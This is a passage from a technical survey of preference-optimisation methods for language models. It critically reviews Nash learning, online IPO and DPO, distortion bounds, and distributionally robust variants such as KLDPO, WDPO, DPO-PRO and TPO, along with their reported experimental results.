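2. Make responses that beat the blend more likely: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\exp\!\big(\eta_t\,p(y\succ\bar\pi_t)\big)$.

With $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$, the blend in the first step is the reference policy, so the first update gives IPO's solution with $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the three-response example at $\beta=0.1$ with a uniform reference, the first three updates give $y_2$ a probability of 62%, 75% and 79%, which converges to 83%. After $T$ steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. This bound applies to the latest policy, so there is no need to keep the earlier ones.

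The proof applies to a policy stored as a lookup table of probabilities. For a language model, Munos and colleagues sample one response from the current policy and another from the blend, then use the preference model's output as the reward in ordinary policy-gradient training. Sampling whole responses from the blend takes too much computation, so they blend the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution.

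Munos and colleagues tested this on summarisation, with PaLM 2 as the judge. The best of six settings for the blend beat an RLHF model 59.8% of the time, and the worst beat it 28.4% of the time. Pure self-play, with no reference policy in the blend, won 48.9% of the time, and a policy trained only to beat the fixed reference model won 14.8%. This last policy has IPO's objective with the reference policy as $\mu$, so its low win rate is some evidence for using an opponent that changes during training. But they didn't tune the methods separately, and they say the experiment was meant to show that Nash learning can work in practice, not that it is better.

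### Online IPO

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that a small change to IPO leads to the same equilibrium. Ordinary IPO learns from fixed pairs drawn from $\mu$. Online IPO draws both responses from the current policy, uses a preference model to pick the better one, and applies the same squared-error loss.

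IPO's solution differs from the regularised equilibrium only in using $\mu$ as the opponent. If the current policy generates the pairs, training can stop changing the policy only when it satisfies the equilibrium's fixed-point equation. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that, on average, each update has the same direction as the self-play update in the Nash game.

Online DPO generally converges to a different policy from online IPO. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, raters prefer A 90% of the time, the reference policy is uniform and $\beta=1$. Online DPO gives A a probability of 90%, as RLHF does. Online IPO gives it $\sigma(0.4)$, or about 60%, because a win rate can't exceed 100% and so offsets less of the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

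Online DPO with the same preference model doesn't train on pairs from the dataset's $\mu$ either. Both methods become independent of $\mu$ by combining fresh samples with a preference model that, ideally, doesn't depend on who wrote its training responses. So a developer who wants only that independence has no special reason to choose the Nash objective. The reason to choose it is that no other policy beats the equilibrium policy.

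Calandriello and colleagues tested the online methods with a 770-million-parameter policy. They trained the preference model on comparisons of Reddit summaries but trained and tested the policies on news articles, which introduced a prompt shift for the preference model. With PaLM 2 as the judge, online IPO's summaries beat those from online DPO 60.8% of the time and those from reward-based reinforcement learning 79.1% of the time. The second figure is biased in online IPO's favour, because the researchers chose online IPO's settings by how well it did against that same reinforcement learning model.

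Another result makes it doubtful that the equilibrium explains these differences. The researchers ran IPO-MD, which applies the IPO loss to pairs from the blended policy. For the same settings, IPO-MD has the same fixed point as the practical version of Nash-MD, but the judge preferred IPO-MD to Nash-MD 60.8% of the time. Methods with the same fixed point can evidently differ as much as methods with different fixed points. The researchers tuned the two methods separately, so their final settings may have differed, but the loss and the way of sampling seem to matter a lot.

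### Distortion: how much satisfaction users can lose

Winning half of all comparisons doesn't guarantee that users are satisfied, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not how strongly. To measure the possible loss, Gölz and colleagues give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that the user prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$. The constant $\kappa$ (they call it $\beta$) measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If a user picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 99% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6.

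The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method's policy achieves, in the worst case over all populations. "Allowed" means within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. With unlimited data, the results depend on the quantity

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

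| Setting | Nash learning | RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit, independent draws from $\mu$ | $D(\kappa)$ | At most $D(\kappa)^2$, and at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large |
| KL limit, independent draws from $\mu$ | $D(\kappa)$ | Can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ |
| KL limit, correlated pairs | $D(\kappa)$ | No limit for any $\kappa$ |

For $\kappa = 4.6$, $D$ is about 2.34, so in this model Nash learning always achieves at least 43% of the achievable average utility. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee better than $D(\kappa)$ for every population.

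The proof for Nash learning starts from the fact that the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Because the logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the relevant range, this win rate gives a lower bound on the equilibrium policy's own average utility. The proof does not use the behaviour policy $\mu$ and requires only that the data contain every pair often enough to estimate its win rate.

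An example with 100 users shows how the RLHF policy comes to depend on the sampling distribution $\mu$. The users can receive a plain answer, a specialist answer, or an excellent answer from a stronger model.

| | Plain | Specialist | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 95 users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 5 users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The model in training writes the plain and specialist answers equally often. It writes the excellent answer so rarely that the KL limit rules it out, leaving a choice between the other two. With $\kappa=4.6$, a randomly chosen user prefers the plain answer to the specialist one 68% of the time.

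Now suppose that 98% of the responses in the preference data are the excellent answer, because the developer reused data from the stronger model. The plain answer beats the excellent one 4.8% of the time, and the specialist answer does so 5.9% of the time. Most users prefer the plain answer to the specialist one, but they choose either over the excellent answer so rarely that this preference hardly affects the win rates. The five specialists choose their answer almost every time. The specialist answer therefore has the higher win rate against $\mu$, 6.6% to 5.9%. RLHF gives it the higher reward, and if the KL limit is loose enough, the policy writes it nearly every time. Average utility is then almost four times lower than it could have been.

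If the data contained equal numbers of all three answers, RLHF would favour the plain answer. Nash learning favours the plain answer in both cases, because the KL limit restricts its two players to two of the answers, and people prefer the plain one of those two.

Gölz and colleagues' exponential result relies on this kind of mismatch between $\mu$ and the reference policy. It is an open question whether RLHF can do so badly when the two are the same, as in the textbook recipe. The last row of the table may matter more in practice, since developers often choose pairs deliberately, as with the large-versus-small pairs for OLMo 3.

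### Errors in the preference model

All these guarantees assume that the preference model is right about every pair, which a model trained on finite data won't be. In the three-response example, suppose the data contain few comparisons of $y_2$ with $y_0$, and the model predicts that $y_2$ wins 45% of the time instead of the true 70%. The equilibrium without a KL penalty then switches from always writing $y_2$ to always writing $y_0$. So the equilibrium can still depend on $\mu$ through the preference model's errors.

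Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, work out how much such errors can cost. They measure the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, which is zero at equilibrium and otherwise twice the amount by which the strongest rival's win rate exceeds 50%. A policy that always writes $y_0$ loses to $y_2$ 70% of the time, so its gap is 0.4. For a method that samples candidates from the reference model and solves the game among them, they prove that

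$$\text{gap} \le 3\,\varepsilon\,C.$$

The preference model's typical error on pairs from the reference policy is $\varepsilon$. $C$ measures how badly that policy covers the possible responses, and equals one divided by the probability of its least likely response. With three equally likely responses and a typical error of five percentage points, the gap is at most 0.45, so a rival might win up to 72.5% of the time. If the least likely response instead has a probability of one in a thousand, the bound is 150, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1.

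Hosseini and colleagues also construct cases in which no method can beat this by more than a constant factor. Language models give most possible responses probabilities far below one in a thousand, so the theory offers no useful worst-case guarantee for them. Nash methods may still work in practice. In tests on three preference datasets, the sampling methods improved substantially on the starting model, and they matched a fine-tuned model on Reddit summaries.

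Training makes the problem harder because, as the policy changes, its responses become less like those the preference model was trained on. The policy is also rewarded for responses that the preference model overrates. The KL penalty limits both effects.

### Policies that mix responses

An equilibrium may also randomise in ways that look odd to a user. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy produces A and B one-sixth of the time each, and C two-thirds of the time. C is common because it beats A, which would otherwise dominate. The policy still gives B to one user in six, even though people prefer A to B 90% of the time.

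Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, without a KL penalty and assuming no ties, the equilibrium policy randomises between responses exactly when no single response beats every other by majority vote. In that case, it uses at least three responses. They regard this randomisation as a benefit, because always giving the majority's favourite can hide minority views, especially on questions of opinion.

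Munos and colleagues make a similar case with three groups of raters of nearly equal size, each with a different favourite comparison. The equilibrium gives the three responses nearly equal probabilities, and these shift by a few points if the groups' sizes do. A policy that simply maximises a fitted reward would write one response every time and could switch to another after a tiny change in the groups. (A KL penalty would soften that switch too.)

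It is hard to say how often mixing would happen. In Liu and colleagues' model, where raters' rankings are largely random, the chance that some response beats all the others approaches zero as the number of responses grows. With three raters, it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. Real raters agree much more about which answers are bad, so an overall favourite is probably more common than the model suggests. A factual question with one clearly correct answer would probably lead to no mixing.

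### Comparisons with DPO on larger models

The evidence from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters looks good for Nash methods at first. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) independently reimplements Direct Nash Optimization, a 2024 method that approaches the equilibrium in rounds. In each round, the current model writes five answers to each prompt and GPT-4o adds a sixth. GPT-4o then scores all six, and the model trains with the DPO loss on pairs of answers whose scores are far apart.

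The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| Direct Nash Optimization, three rounds | 45.3% | 18.4% |

Much of the lead seems to come from GPT-4o's answers. When Tsai and colleagues left them out of a separate set of Llama runs, the score fell from 43.9% to 37.0%, the same score as offline DPO. The comparison isn't controlled, since the runs also differ in data and amount of training, but it gives little evidence that the game itself produced the gain. GPT-4o was also the teacher, judge and opponent, so some of the improvement may come from answers becoming more like GPT-4o's. Each result comes from a single run, and Mistral's answers became more than five times as long.

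The practical method also differs from the theory. Exact Direct Nash Optimization rewards a response for its win rate against the current policy, and its guarantee covers an average of the policies from all the rounds. The researchers didn't evaluate that average. In the version they ran, GPT-4o gives each answer a single score. These scores put a prompt's six answers in a consistent order, so the training pairs for that prompt can't form a cycle within a round. Handling cyclic preferences was the main reason for replacing rewards with a game, but Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this ability.

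A fairer test would compare Nash training with online DPO, giving both the same fresh samples and the same judge. Tsai and colleagues ran online DPO with little tuning, and it ended up worse than the starting model, so they draw no conclusion from it. The published scores they cite are also inconclusive. On the standard version of AlpacaEval 2, INPO, another Nash method, scored 42.6%, and SimPO, an offline method that doesn't use a game, scored 44.7%. Both used Llama-3-8B, but SimPO started from the stronger, instruction-tuned version.

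Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that training against one opponent at a time makes the policy oscillate and explore too little. They instead train the policy against several opponents at once, such as its own earlier versions, and report better results on instruction-following than earlier Nash methods. If the benefit holds up, it must come from how training proceeds, because an exact two-player equilibrium without a KL penalty already wins at least half the time against any mixture of opponents. Its win rate against a mixture is the average of its win rates against the members.

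Nash training also requires more resources than offline DPO. Tsai and colleagues trained only a small adapter on a model of at most 8 billion parameters, yet three rounds on about 64,000 prompts took roughly 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs.

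## Training for the worst case over prompts, groups and labels

Nash learning and SRPO change what each response is compared with. Other methods train with an ordinary loss, usually DPO's, and try to keep it low when the data change. They use distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the largest expected loss over a range of possible data distributions. SRPO also solves a min-max problem, but it maximises over a second policy that revises drafts rather than over data distributions.

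### The worst case in an ambiguity set

Let $z$ be a training example, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the winner. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be its loss and $P$ the training distribution. Ordinary training minimises the average loss under $P$. Robust training instead solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\;D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The distributions within distance $\rho$ of $P$ form the ambiguity set, and $\rho$ is its radius. (The literature uses $\rho$ in this way, so from here on it does not mean the prompt distribution.) A radius of zero gives ordinary training.

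If $D$ is the KL divergence, the inner problem has a familiar solution. Suppose $P$ gives example $i$ a weight of $p_i$. Replace the limit on the distance with a penalty, and choose new weights $q$ to maximise

$$\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i - \lambda\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

This is the RLHF problem with examples in place of responses, losses in place of rewards and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The solution therefore has the same form:

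$$q_i = \frac{p_i\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j p_j\exp(\ell_j/\lambda)}.$$

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis show in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) that the worst-case loss over a KL set of radius $\rho$ equals the minimum over $\lambda>0$ of $\lambda\rho + \lambda\log\sum_i p_i\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)$. A larger radius corresponds to a smaller minimising $\lambda$.

Take three equally common examples with losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.5.

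| $\lambda$ | Weights | Weighted loss | KL divergence from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.18, 0.18, 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.06, 0.06, 0.87 | 1.33 | 0.62 |

At $\lambda=1$, the third example counts for about 65% of the loss instead of 33%. Training then works mostly on that example until its loss comes down.

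Reweighting gives extra weight to high-loss examples, whatever caused the loss. The extra weight is useful if the third example is a rare kind of request that the model handles badly, but if a rater labelled the pair wrongly, training concentrates on a mistake.

A KL set cannot add unseen prompts, because multiplying an example's zero probability under $P$ by any weight still gives zero. No distribution in a KL set around a dataset of Reddit posts includes news articles, whatever the set's radius.

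The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move between examples to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein set can therefore contain prompts that never appeared in training, provided that they are close to ones that did. Researchers have to choose how to measure closeness, and for text they usually use the distance between embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model.

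### Protecting the whole data distribution

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply both kinds of set to DPO. Their sets cover the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. The KL version, KLDPO, uses the exponential weights above with a fixed $\lambda$. The Wasserstein version, WDPO, approximates the worst case by adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

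$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \rho\,\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i\|\nabla_z\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2}.$$

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes with the input, so the penalty favours policies whose loss changes little when the input changes slightly. The approximation holds when the radius is small and shrinks as the dataset grows.

If the policy is flexible enough to fit the raters' preferences, KLDPO trains it as if those preferences were weaker. For example, if raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, KLDPO gives extra weight to the comparisons that B won, because their loss is higher. At $\lambda=1$, the best policy behaves as if raters preferred A only 75% of the time. In general, KLDPO multiplies the log-odds of each preference by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Ordinary DPO gives the same policy if its $\beta$ is $(1+\lambda)/\lambda$ times as large.

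For an unrestricted policy and Bradley–Terry preferences, KLDPO is DPO with a stronger penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The extra weight on rare prompts makes no difference, because such a policy can fit every prompt separately. Reweighting prompts helps only if capacity or data are limited, or training stops early.

In one test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on short texts with preferences that mostly rewarded fear, then shifted the test preferences towards anger. DPO did best near the training preferences and got much worse as the shift grew, while both robust methods stayed stable. In another, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on pairs of qualities scored by a reward model, such as truthfulness and complexity. They report that both robust methods beat DPO on all five test qualities, including three that training had not used.

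The third test measured general ability on a public set of benchmarks. The apparently very large gains for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are less impressive when compared with Jian and Yang's separate DPO results, which use the same starting model and benchmarks.

| Method | Following instructions | Hard mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Xu and colleagues | 62% | 3% | 44% |
| KLDPO, $\lambda=0.005$ | 72% | 24% | 34% |
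| KLDPO, $\lambda=0.01$ | 75% | 22% | 36% |
| DPO, Jian and Yang | 75% | 20% | 38% |

The two teams used different training prompts and settings, so this is not a controlled comparison. But KLDPO scores about as well as the other team's plain DPO, which suggests that the first DPO run damaged the model and KLDPO avoided the damage. The very small $\lambda$ may explain why. At $\lambda=0.005$, a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight, so each training step depends on only a few pairs, which could easily change the model less.

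In theory, robustness had also seemed to require much more data. For a simplified class of policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in WDPO's parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, while DPO's bound shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for WDPO and 4 times for DPO.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) proves the faster rate for WDPO and KLDPO too, so the slow rate was a weakness of the earlier proof. The paper also proposes an online method that works with KL, Wasserstein or chi-squared uncertainty sets. The current policy generates two responses, and a regression fits the change in their log-ratio to the difference in their rewards. The paper reports that this method beats earlier robust methods on the fear-and-anger task and on the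 individual qualities that the reward model scores.

### Protecting groups

A developer who knows which group each comparison came from can protect the groups directly. Ramesh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as group-robust preference optimisation. It shares an acronym with group-relative policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning algorithm, but is otherwise unrelated. The method computes a separate DPO loss $L_g$ for each group and solves

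$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\omega}\,\sum_g \omega_g\,L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $\omega_g$ are positive and add up to one. If any weights are allowed, the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss.

We can see the effect of training for the worst case in the earlier example, where a model must write long answers with the same probability for every request. Raters usually prefer long answers to requests for explanations and short answers to requests for facts. The table compares DPO with two robust versions. One allows the share of each kind of request to change by up to 20 percentage points, and the other allows any mix.

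| Share of explanations in training | Long answers, DPO | Robust to a 20-point change | Robust to any mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 83% | 69% | 50% |

When explanations make up 90% of the training mix, the 20-point version lowers the loss on facts from 1.45 to 1.01 but raises the loss on explanations from 0.34 to 0.45. If the mix stays the same after training, the average loss is higher as a result. The optimum still depends on the training mix, although it varies less than DPO's.

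The last column doesn't depend on the mix, because the ambiguity set contains every mix. But its value, 50%, is the same as the reference policy's before training. The two groups want opposite things, and the model can't lower the loss for one without raising it for the other. A model that can distinguish the requests could avoid this trade-off, but the objective would still depend on which prompts and responses represent each group in the data.

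Another problem is that some groups have a high loss because their members disagree, and no policy can remove that part of the loss. Group-robust training may keep giving such a group more weight while other groups could still benefit from it.

### Robust reward models and reinforcement learning

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply worst-case training to both stages of RLHF. First they fit a reward model that minimises the worst-case Bradley–Terry loss. Then they train a policy to maximise its worst-case reward over prompts, minus the KL penalty. They also test a robust version of DPO.

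Their sets use the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In principle, such a set can include prompts that never appeared in training, but the algorithm only changes the weights within each small batch. At a radius of 0.2, it moves up to 20% of the weight from the easiest examples to the hardest one. At a radius of 1, it trains on only the hardest example in each batch.

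The researchers trained a reward model with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. The table shows how often the model scored the better response higher, averaged over five runs.

| Radius | All categories | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
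| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

The best radius raises the average by 0.6 points, about one standard error, and doubling that radius lowers the average by 12 points. Reasoning improves more, but Mandal and colleagues say they don't know why robustness should help reasoning in particular.

Results at large radii also vary a lot between runs. At a radius of 1, one run had accuracy above 70% on every type of reasoning problem, even though the average over five runs was 45%. This variation makes the robust PPO results on RewardBench hard to interpret, because they come from single runs. Average accuracy there rose from 48.7% to 52.3% at a radius of 0.1 and changed by less than two points at every other radius.

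Robust DPO gave clearer gains. On comparisons from MT-Bench, a dataset it had not trained on, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at a radius of 0.4. But accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training source also rose, from 60.9% to 64.5% at a radius of 1. Protection against a shift can't explain that second gain, since there was no shift. Extra training on difficult pairs may be a more efficient use of the data.

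### Protecting only the labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that robust methods should not train for the worst case over prompts and responses. The developer chooses the prompts and a known model writes the responses, so more data reduces the uncertainty about both. More data does not remove disagreement and inconsistency among raters. An uncertainty set that covers prompts, responses and labels can also put weight on very unlikely prompts, which may slow learning on the ones that matter.

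This is a good argument about noise in the training data, but it doesn't cover the prompts users send after release. The developer doesn't choose those prompts, and collecting more from the same source as the training data may not produce prompts like them.

Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate $q$ of how often raters prefer one response to the other. It allows any true preference $p$ with $(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q)$ and trains on the value that most contradicts the policy. If the policy favours the first response, this value is

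$$\hat p = q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. At $\rho=0.1$, a preference of 99% becomes 96%, and one of 70% becomes about 56%. For a preference of 55%, the allowed values lie on both sides of 50%, so the best policy favours neither response more than the reference policy does. Training thus ignores weak preferences and keeps most of the strong ones. The calculation adds almost nothing to the cost of DPO.

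If each pair has only a single yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1 and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. To benefit from DPO-PRO, a developer needs several votes per pair, repeated answers from a model acting as judge, or scores from a reward model. Without these, the developer can smooth the labels, for example by treating a win as 95% instead of 100%.

Kim and colleagues trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback, with preferences from a reward model, and reversed each label with probability 0%, 30% or 60%. The table shows how often the same reward model preferred the trained model's response to the winning response in the dataset. Dr.DPO is an earlier robust method meant for noisy data.

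| Method | No reversals | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

By this measure, DPO-PRO trails both other methods at 30% noise, although Kim and colleagues state that it wins at every noise level. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it also trails both methods when there is no noise and is ahead only at 60%.

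The 60% setting is a strange test because it reverses most of the labels, which turns a true preference of 90% into 42%. All preferences then fall within 10 points of an even split. At $\rho=0.1$, DPO-PRO ignores every preference within about 15 points of an even split, so its exact optimum is the reference policy. DPO-PRO probably does better here because it learns less from misleading labels.

A second experiment used data from ARMMAN, a non-profit that phones pregnant women and new mothers in India with health advice. The model takes an instruction about whom to prioritise and generates a formula for allocating a limited number of calls. Without added noise, DPO scored 55.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% of the labels reversed, DPO scored 45.0% and DPO-PRO 63.9%. Adding noise shouldn't raise DPO-PRO's score by 29 points, so chance may have played a large part in these results.

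### Reweighting parts of a response

Distributionally robust token optimisation (DRTO), developed by Jin and colleagues, applies robust optimisation within each response. It builds on an existing algorithm that combines PPO with per-token rewards from a model already trained with DPO. DRTO divides each response into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, rather than reweighting individual tokens as its name suggests. It places the cuts at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 5%, which often mark the start of a new reasoning step.

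The KL version reweights each span in a batch by the exponential of its average loss. The chi-squared version minimises the mean of the span losses plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ times their standard deviation, so it penalises uneven performance across spans. Neither version changes the prompts or the labels.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems. The baseline is the token-reward algorithm without the robust part.

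| Test | Baseline | Chi-squared version | KL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 73.2% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| The same problems in Spanish | 66.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 18.0% | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 26.3% | 27.3% | 26.3% |

The largest gain is on school mathematics, which the researchers describe as the test closest to the training data. If the method mainly protected against shifts, the gains in Spanish and science would probably be larger. However, the gain disappeared when the researchers trained and tested on the same school mathematics dataset, where the baseline scored 80.2% and the robust versions about 80%. Each result comes from one training run, and the competition test has only 500 problems, so sampling error alone is nearly two points.

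The coding results are mixed. On one Python benchmark, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 69.4%, the baseline 60.6%, and the robust versions 69.0% and 70.2%, so the robust versions mostly recovered what the baseline had lost. They took 16 to 17% longer to train than the baseline.

### TPO: three nested shifts

Jian and Yang combine several of these protections in tri-level preference optimisation (TPO). The outer level changes the mix of groups, the middle level changes the prompts within each group, and the innermost level changes the label for each prompt and response pair. Each level has its own radius, so the worst case at one level doesn't reduce how much another level can change.

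The innermost level has a neat closed form. Let $M$ be the DPO margin, which is $\beta$ times the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, and let $\varphi(M)=\log(1+e^{-M})$ be the usual loss. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(M)+\varepsilon\,\varphi(-M) = \varphi(M)+\varepsilon M,$$

because $\varphi(-M)-\varphi(M)=M$. The set allows any $\varepsilon$ up to the label radius $\rho$. For a positive margin, the worst case is $\varepsilon=\rho$, and for a negative margin, it is $\varepsilon=0$. The robust loss is therefore

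$$\varphi(M)+\rho\,\max(M,0).$$

The second term is a margin penalty, a charge for being confident. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1/(1+e^M)=\rho$, so the target margin is

$$M^* = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\qquad\text{for } 0<\rho<\tfrac12.$$

TPO's target margin is 4.60 at $\rho=0.01$, 2.94 at $\rho=0.05$ (a 95% preference for the winner), 1.39 at $\rho=0.2$, and zero from $\rho=0.5$ upwards. Like IPO, TPO therefore has a finite target even for a pair that one response always wins. IPO's target margin is 0.5, the same as TPO's at $\rho\approx0.38$.

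TPO's penalty reduces strong preferences more, while DPO-PRO's makes the largest reductions where raters are evenly split. With $\rho=0.05$, TPO fits a preference of 66.5% if raters prefer one response 70% of the time, and 95% if they always prefer it.

Training repeats these steps for each batch:

1. Move the embedding of each prompt slightly in the direction that raises the loss, with a penalty on the squared distance moved. The responses stay the same.
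2. Increase the weights of groups with high losses, within the group radius.
3. Update the policy on the reweighted loss.

The first step trains the policy to keep preferring the same response when the prompt changes slightly. It covers changes that are close to the original prompt in the embedding space, but these may not correspond to any real text. Jian and Yang acknowledge that the step may miss some real variation in prompts.

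### How well TPO works

The main test reuses the emotion data. The prompts are the first four tokens of short social-media texts, and a reward model scores the completions, with a weight of 80% on fear and 20% on anger. Jian and Yang sampled eight completions per prompt and paired the best with the worst. They then built three shifts and a combination of all three:

- An automatic clustering method sorted the examples into six groups. The largest made up 40% of the training data and the smallest 3%, while in the test all six were equally common.
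- At most one word in each prompt changed to a synonym, from a list of six words.
- The weights on fear and anger were the other way round.

The table shows the results under the combined shift, averaged over three runs. Accuracy is how often a model's implicit reward is higher for the preferred response, and the worst-group figure is the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average | Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst group | Llama-3.2-1B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, worst group |
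|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.60% | 76.40% | 87.44% | 82.61% |
| Dr.DPO | 81.27% | 75.22% | 85.51% | 79.13% |
| WDPO | 84.21% | 78.76% | 86.71% | 81.16% |
| TPO | 85.25% | 79.94% | 88.31% | 83.19% |

On the Qwen model, TPO clearly beats DPO, but its lead over WDPO is small compared with the variation between runs, especially for the worst group. On the Llama model, TPO leads DPO by less than a point.

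On the Llama model, WDPO and Dr.DPO both score below plain DPO under the combined shift. Dr.DPO also scores below DPO in every other setting, and WDPO beats DPO only in worst-group accuracy under the prompt shift, by 0.4 points. A robust objective can therefore do worse than the ordinary one even under the kind of shift it was designed for.

Versions of TPO with only one protection switched on give a surprising result for the Qwen model.

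| Protection | Worst group, group shift | Worst group, preference shift | Worst group, combined shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 76.15% | 78.16% | 76.40% |
| Groups only | 76.76% | 79.24% | 76.11% |
| Labels only | 77.98% | 79.99% | 76.11% |
| Prompts only | 80.43% | 83.03% | 79.65% |
| All three | 81.65% | 82.34% | 79.94% |

Moving the prompt embeddings helps more under the group shift than reweighting the groups does, and more under the preference shift than the margin penalty does. It also gives nearly all of TPO's gain in worst-group accuracy under the combined shift. These results look more like a general benefit of training on slightly altered inputs than the effect of three protections that each counter a different shift. The group-only version, which Jian and Yang describe as including the method of Ramesh and colleagues as a special case, barely helps here.

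TPO also improved larger models, raising average accuracy over the four shifted tests from 76.1% to 80.0% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 84.0% to 89.2% for Llama-3.2-3B. But plain DPO scored lower on these models than on smaller ones from the same families, so the DPO runs may have been poorly tuned.

The shifts are also quite mild. Swapping the weights on fear and anger lowered DPO's results by only two to four points, so the two sets of preferences must agree on most pairs. The tests do not examine any text the trained models write, and they provide little evidence about the real changes of domain described earlier, such as moving from Reddit posts to news articles.

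After training on UltraFeedback instead, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 28.8% on six general benchmarks with TPO, 28.3% with DPO, 28.0% with WDPO and 29.0% with Dr.DPO, so robust training did no obvious harm to general ability. TPO added about 15 minutes to the training time on two GPUs.

### The cost of caution and the choice of radius

Ordinary training minimises the average training loss, so a worst-case objective can't achieve a lower one. Whether it also performs worse in practice varies between experiments. DPO-PRO scored much lower than DPO on the public health task without noise. Mandal and colleagues' robust DPO and TPO on the Llama model both improved accuracy even without a shift, perhaps because they reduced overfitting.

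The radius sets how cautious the training is, and no method here offers a good way to choose it. The right value depends on the size of the future shift, which the developer doesn't know. Performance on familiar data is a poor guide, because the radius that performs best there will be near zero if robustness hurts performance, or whichever value reduces overfitting most if robustness helps for other reasons.

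Jian and Yang chose TPO's settings on validation data without a shift, which is at least fair because it doesn't use the shifted test results. They found that accuracy changed little across most radii but fell when the label radius was too large. Mandal and colleagues' reward model was much more sensitive to the radius, and their best radius differed between reward models and DPO, and between test sets. The choice is harder for TPO because it has three radii.

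### What the guarantee covers

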